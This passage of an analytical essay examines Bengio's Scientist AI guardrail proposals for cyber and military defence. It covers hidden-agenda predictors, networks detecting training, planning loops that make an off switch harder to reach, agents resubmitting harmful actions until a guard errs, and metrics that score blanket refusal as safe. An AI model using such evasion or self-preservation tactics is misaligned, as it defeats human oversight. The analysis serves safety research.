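|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Predicts a few seconds of flight | Lethal within range of the gun | Destroy whatever passes the threat test | It cannot represent anything else |
| AlphaZero | Superhuman, on a board | Legal moves | Win the game | Its world ends at the board |
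| CodeMender | Broad knowledge of software | Attacks and repairs in an isolated environment | Repair a flaw | Permissions and checks |
| Scientist AI alone | Superhuman and general | Returning a probability | None, if training works | It has no preference to act on |
| Scientist AI inside an agent | The same | Whatever people connect | Whatever the surrounding code states | The code and the guardrail |

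Phalanx has a goal and a gun, so it stays bounded mostly because it lacks intelligence. It can work without intelligence because its problem is narrow. A missile may weave or arrive with decoys, but it has to follow the laws of motion and come to the ship.

A hostile AI has more options. If it can't break into the hospital's software, it might imitate a surgeon's voice and ask the help desk for a new password. A defence that knew only about software would miss this, so the defence also needs to know about voices, surgeons and tired staff. It needs to know about itself too, because a sensible attacker would try to disable it first. Keeping it ignorant of its own off switch would leave a gap. The 2025 proposal reflects the general point by requiring a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

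The interceptor's record is therefore little evidence that a defence that has to out-think its opponent would be safe. Such a defence can't have the limit that made the interceptor safe, so it must rely on a different one. Narrow agents are a partial exception. According to the proposal, an AI that only drives a car might be safe enough if its knowledge and actions stay within driving. That could work for well-defined parts of a defence, but an attacker would look for gaps between those parts.

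Scientist AI has also moved closer to modelling itself. Under the 2025 proposal, users would leave the AI out of their questions where possible, or ask about an imaginary world in which its answers had no effect. The 2026 version explicitly represents its own published predictions and what they would cause. This gives it a good part of a self-model, so its safety depends even more on having no goals.

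### Can training for accuracy produce a goal?

Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on a fixed set of data, so that nothing it causes can improve its score. They call this consequence invariance, and it is meant to keep the predictor from trying to make the world easier to predict. Suppose developers have two versions of a predictor, and the first one's forecasts of break-ins came true more often because administrators acted on them. The developers would break the rule if they chose the first version for that reason, but they could still choose whichever version better explains the fixed data.

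Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical test for whether a predictor favours one future over another that was equally likely beforehand. In a simplified version, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a prediction nudges it because people act on what they read. The two directions are mirror images, so a neutral predictor that gives "up" a 75% chance at −3 must give it a 25% chance at +3. A predictor steering the number towards 5 would give "up" 75% at both places and fail. But they point out that a predictor steering it towards 0 would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. A thermostat set to the exact middle of its scale could therefore count as neutral. Adding a random offset to the starting point fixes this problem in a variant of the example, but real situations may not have a symmetry to test.

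A goal could also arise inside the network by accident. The 2025 proposal replied that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer, and that ten extra bits would cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. That covers the theories but not the neural network that evaluates them. The 2026 paper addresses the network with a theorem:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If we group all possible predictors by approximate training error before any training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group.

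Suppose a hidden plan works only if the guardrail wrongly answers "safe" to 40 particular questions, and a random predictor has an even chance of doing so on each. Then about one in a trillion predictors is dangerous. If training multiplies that share by a thousand, it is still only one in a billion, but a factor of a hundred billion raises the bound to one in ten.

The theorem takes only a few lines to prove, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* is small. It isn't enough for dangerous predictors to be rare before training. Networks that play chess well are extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds them because it rewards good chess. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training does not reward danger in this way, so only an accidental correlation could favour it. This is reasonable, but learning to predict deceptive people and programs might involve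 machinery that is also useful for deceiving. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment to check whether, among predictors with similar training error, signals available to the training process can identify the ones that resemble dangerous predictors. If they can, *C* may be large.

The result covers only harms that need many coordinated errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also makes clear that it leaves out honest mistakes, misuse by people, and agents built on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes matter a good deal in defence. One wrong label was enough for a Patriot crew to shoot down a British Tornado.

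Much of the engineering also remained to be done in mid-2026. The paper sets out what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The nearer-term plan is to adapt existing language models into guardrails, but these models have already learned by imitating people, so the guardrails would not have the full design's protection.

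One of LawZero's experiments bears on whether a network could tell that it was in training. LawZero's *Research* summarises tests on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique developers have used in training to switch off parts of a network. A network might therefore pick up a clue that it is in training even if its text doesn't mention it. These were ordinary language models, and noticing a clue is very different from exploiting it. Even so, designing a network without situational awareness doesn't guarantee that it won't develop any.

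### Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions affect the outcome they predict. Suppose that if Scientist AI gives a bank's payment system a 5% chance of failing tomorrow, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it says 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it gives.

Under the 2025 proposal, the AI would estimate the probability in an imagined case where nobody sees the forecast. This avoids having to choose between forecasts, but it can fail if the imagined case contradicts information the AI already has. In the 2026 version, the AI works out what each possible forecast would cause, and the surrounding code picks among the consistent ones using written rules that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk of harm. Most people would want the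 bank to survive, and it is better to have that preference in readable code than hidden in a network. But by the proposal's own definition of goal-directedness, the preference makes the system as a whole goal-directed to some degree, even if its predictor is not.

Warnings, which are a large part of defence, tend to have the opposite problem. Suppose hospital staff will repair a flaw tonight only if the forecast chance of a break-in is at least 50%. The real chance is 5% if they repair it and 80% if they don't, so no forecast can be accurate. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues allow the code to choose the forecast with the smallest mismatch. A forecast of 50% would be wrong by 45 points, and one of 49% by only 31. The code would therefore output 49%, the staff would leave the flaw unrepaired, and the hospital would face an 80% risk. The guardrail would not block this forecast, because giving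 no forecast would have left the same risk.

A simple remedy is to publish both conditional forecasts, 80% without the repair and 5% with it. Both are true whatever the staff decide, and the staff supply the preference between outcomes. This works as long as someone has time to read the forecasts.

### Joining parts into an agent

A short program could turn the inference machine into an agent. It would list possible actions, use the machine to estimate which is most likely to keep the hospital's network secure for the next year, carry out that action, add the result to the next query, and repeat. The machine would still have no memory or goals, but the program would supply both. The 2025 proposal describes this conversion and warns that someone could do it by accident.

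Instrumental goals could then return without anyone training them in, because the accurate answer to "what would keep it secure?" may include making the system's off switch harder to reach. The proposal itself says that asking for plans could bring back this risk even if the AI has no reward to pursue.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system may be an agent, but reply that its agency would sit outside the predictor, in code that people can inspect. This is an advantage because operators could read the goal and shorten its time horizon from "the next year" to "the next hour". They could also ask whether a plan would make the system harder to switch off and, if the predictor is honest, get a useful answer. With a conventional agent, they might not know there was anything to ask about. But a readable goal can still be a bad one, and the 2026 safety result doesn't extend to the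 combined system.

Putting a guardrail around somebody else's agent is harder, because the agent may treat the guardrail as one more obstacle. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one in every thousand harmful actions the agent submits. If the agent can submit 2,000 such actions, and the errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would spending more computing time on difficult cases, which the Scientist AI proposal plans to do. The proposal says that more research is needed on agents that hide their goals, and suggests that a guarded agent built from Scientist AI would be a better starting point.

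*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use an untrusted AI if the trusted guardrail has to be equally capable. That is a fair question for a developer who has both, but the proposal includes the guardrail mainly on the expectation that some people will build powerful agents anyway.

### When defence means acting

A guardrail can block only the actions that someone submits to it. A hostile AI running on an attacker's computers would not submit its actions, so the guardrail could help only by checking what the defenders' own systems do in response.

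The 2026 paper's safety measure also fits defence poorly. It counts the harm a system adds compared with one that never answers, so a defence that blocked every response would count as perfectly safe even if the intruder took all the hospital's records. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. Phalanx is such a case, because holding fire lets the missile hit the ship.

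Better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite text, a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can always decide which is which. Without such an algorithm, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. There is probably no such algorithm for the rule "Never run a program that would delete patient records", since no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. The proof doesn't show how often a good guardrail would err, and a rule restricted to simple programs might be perfectly enforceable. But some of the permitted outputs that a cautious guard blocks could be urgent repairs.

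Scientist AI could still contribute a lot without acting. It could explain how an intruder probably got in and suggest the test that would best distinguish between the remaining theories. If two theories are equally likely, a test is useful only if its result depends on which one is true, and it settles the matter if the two always give different results. Scientist AI could also forecast attacks and help people design defences in advance, leaving simple machines to carry out the fast responses. This division of work resembles Drexler's, and it works as long as people can foresee the attack well enough to prepare for it.

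An opponent that keeps inventing new attacks faster than people can respond would defeat this arrangement. The 2025 proposal says that a safe, agentic superintelligence may then be necessary to protect humanity. It leaves open how to build one and whether that is possible. The hope is that Scientist AI would help researchers find out, since they could trust its advice more than that of an agent with an interest in the answer.
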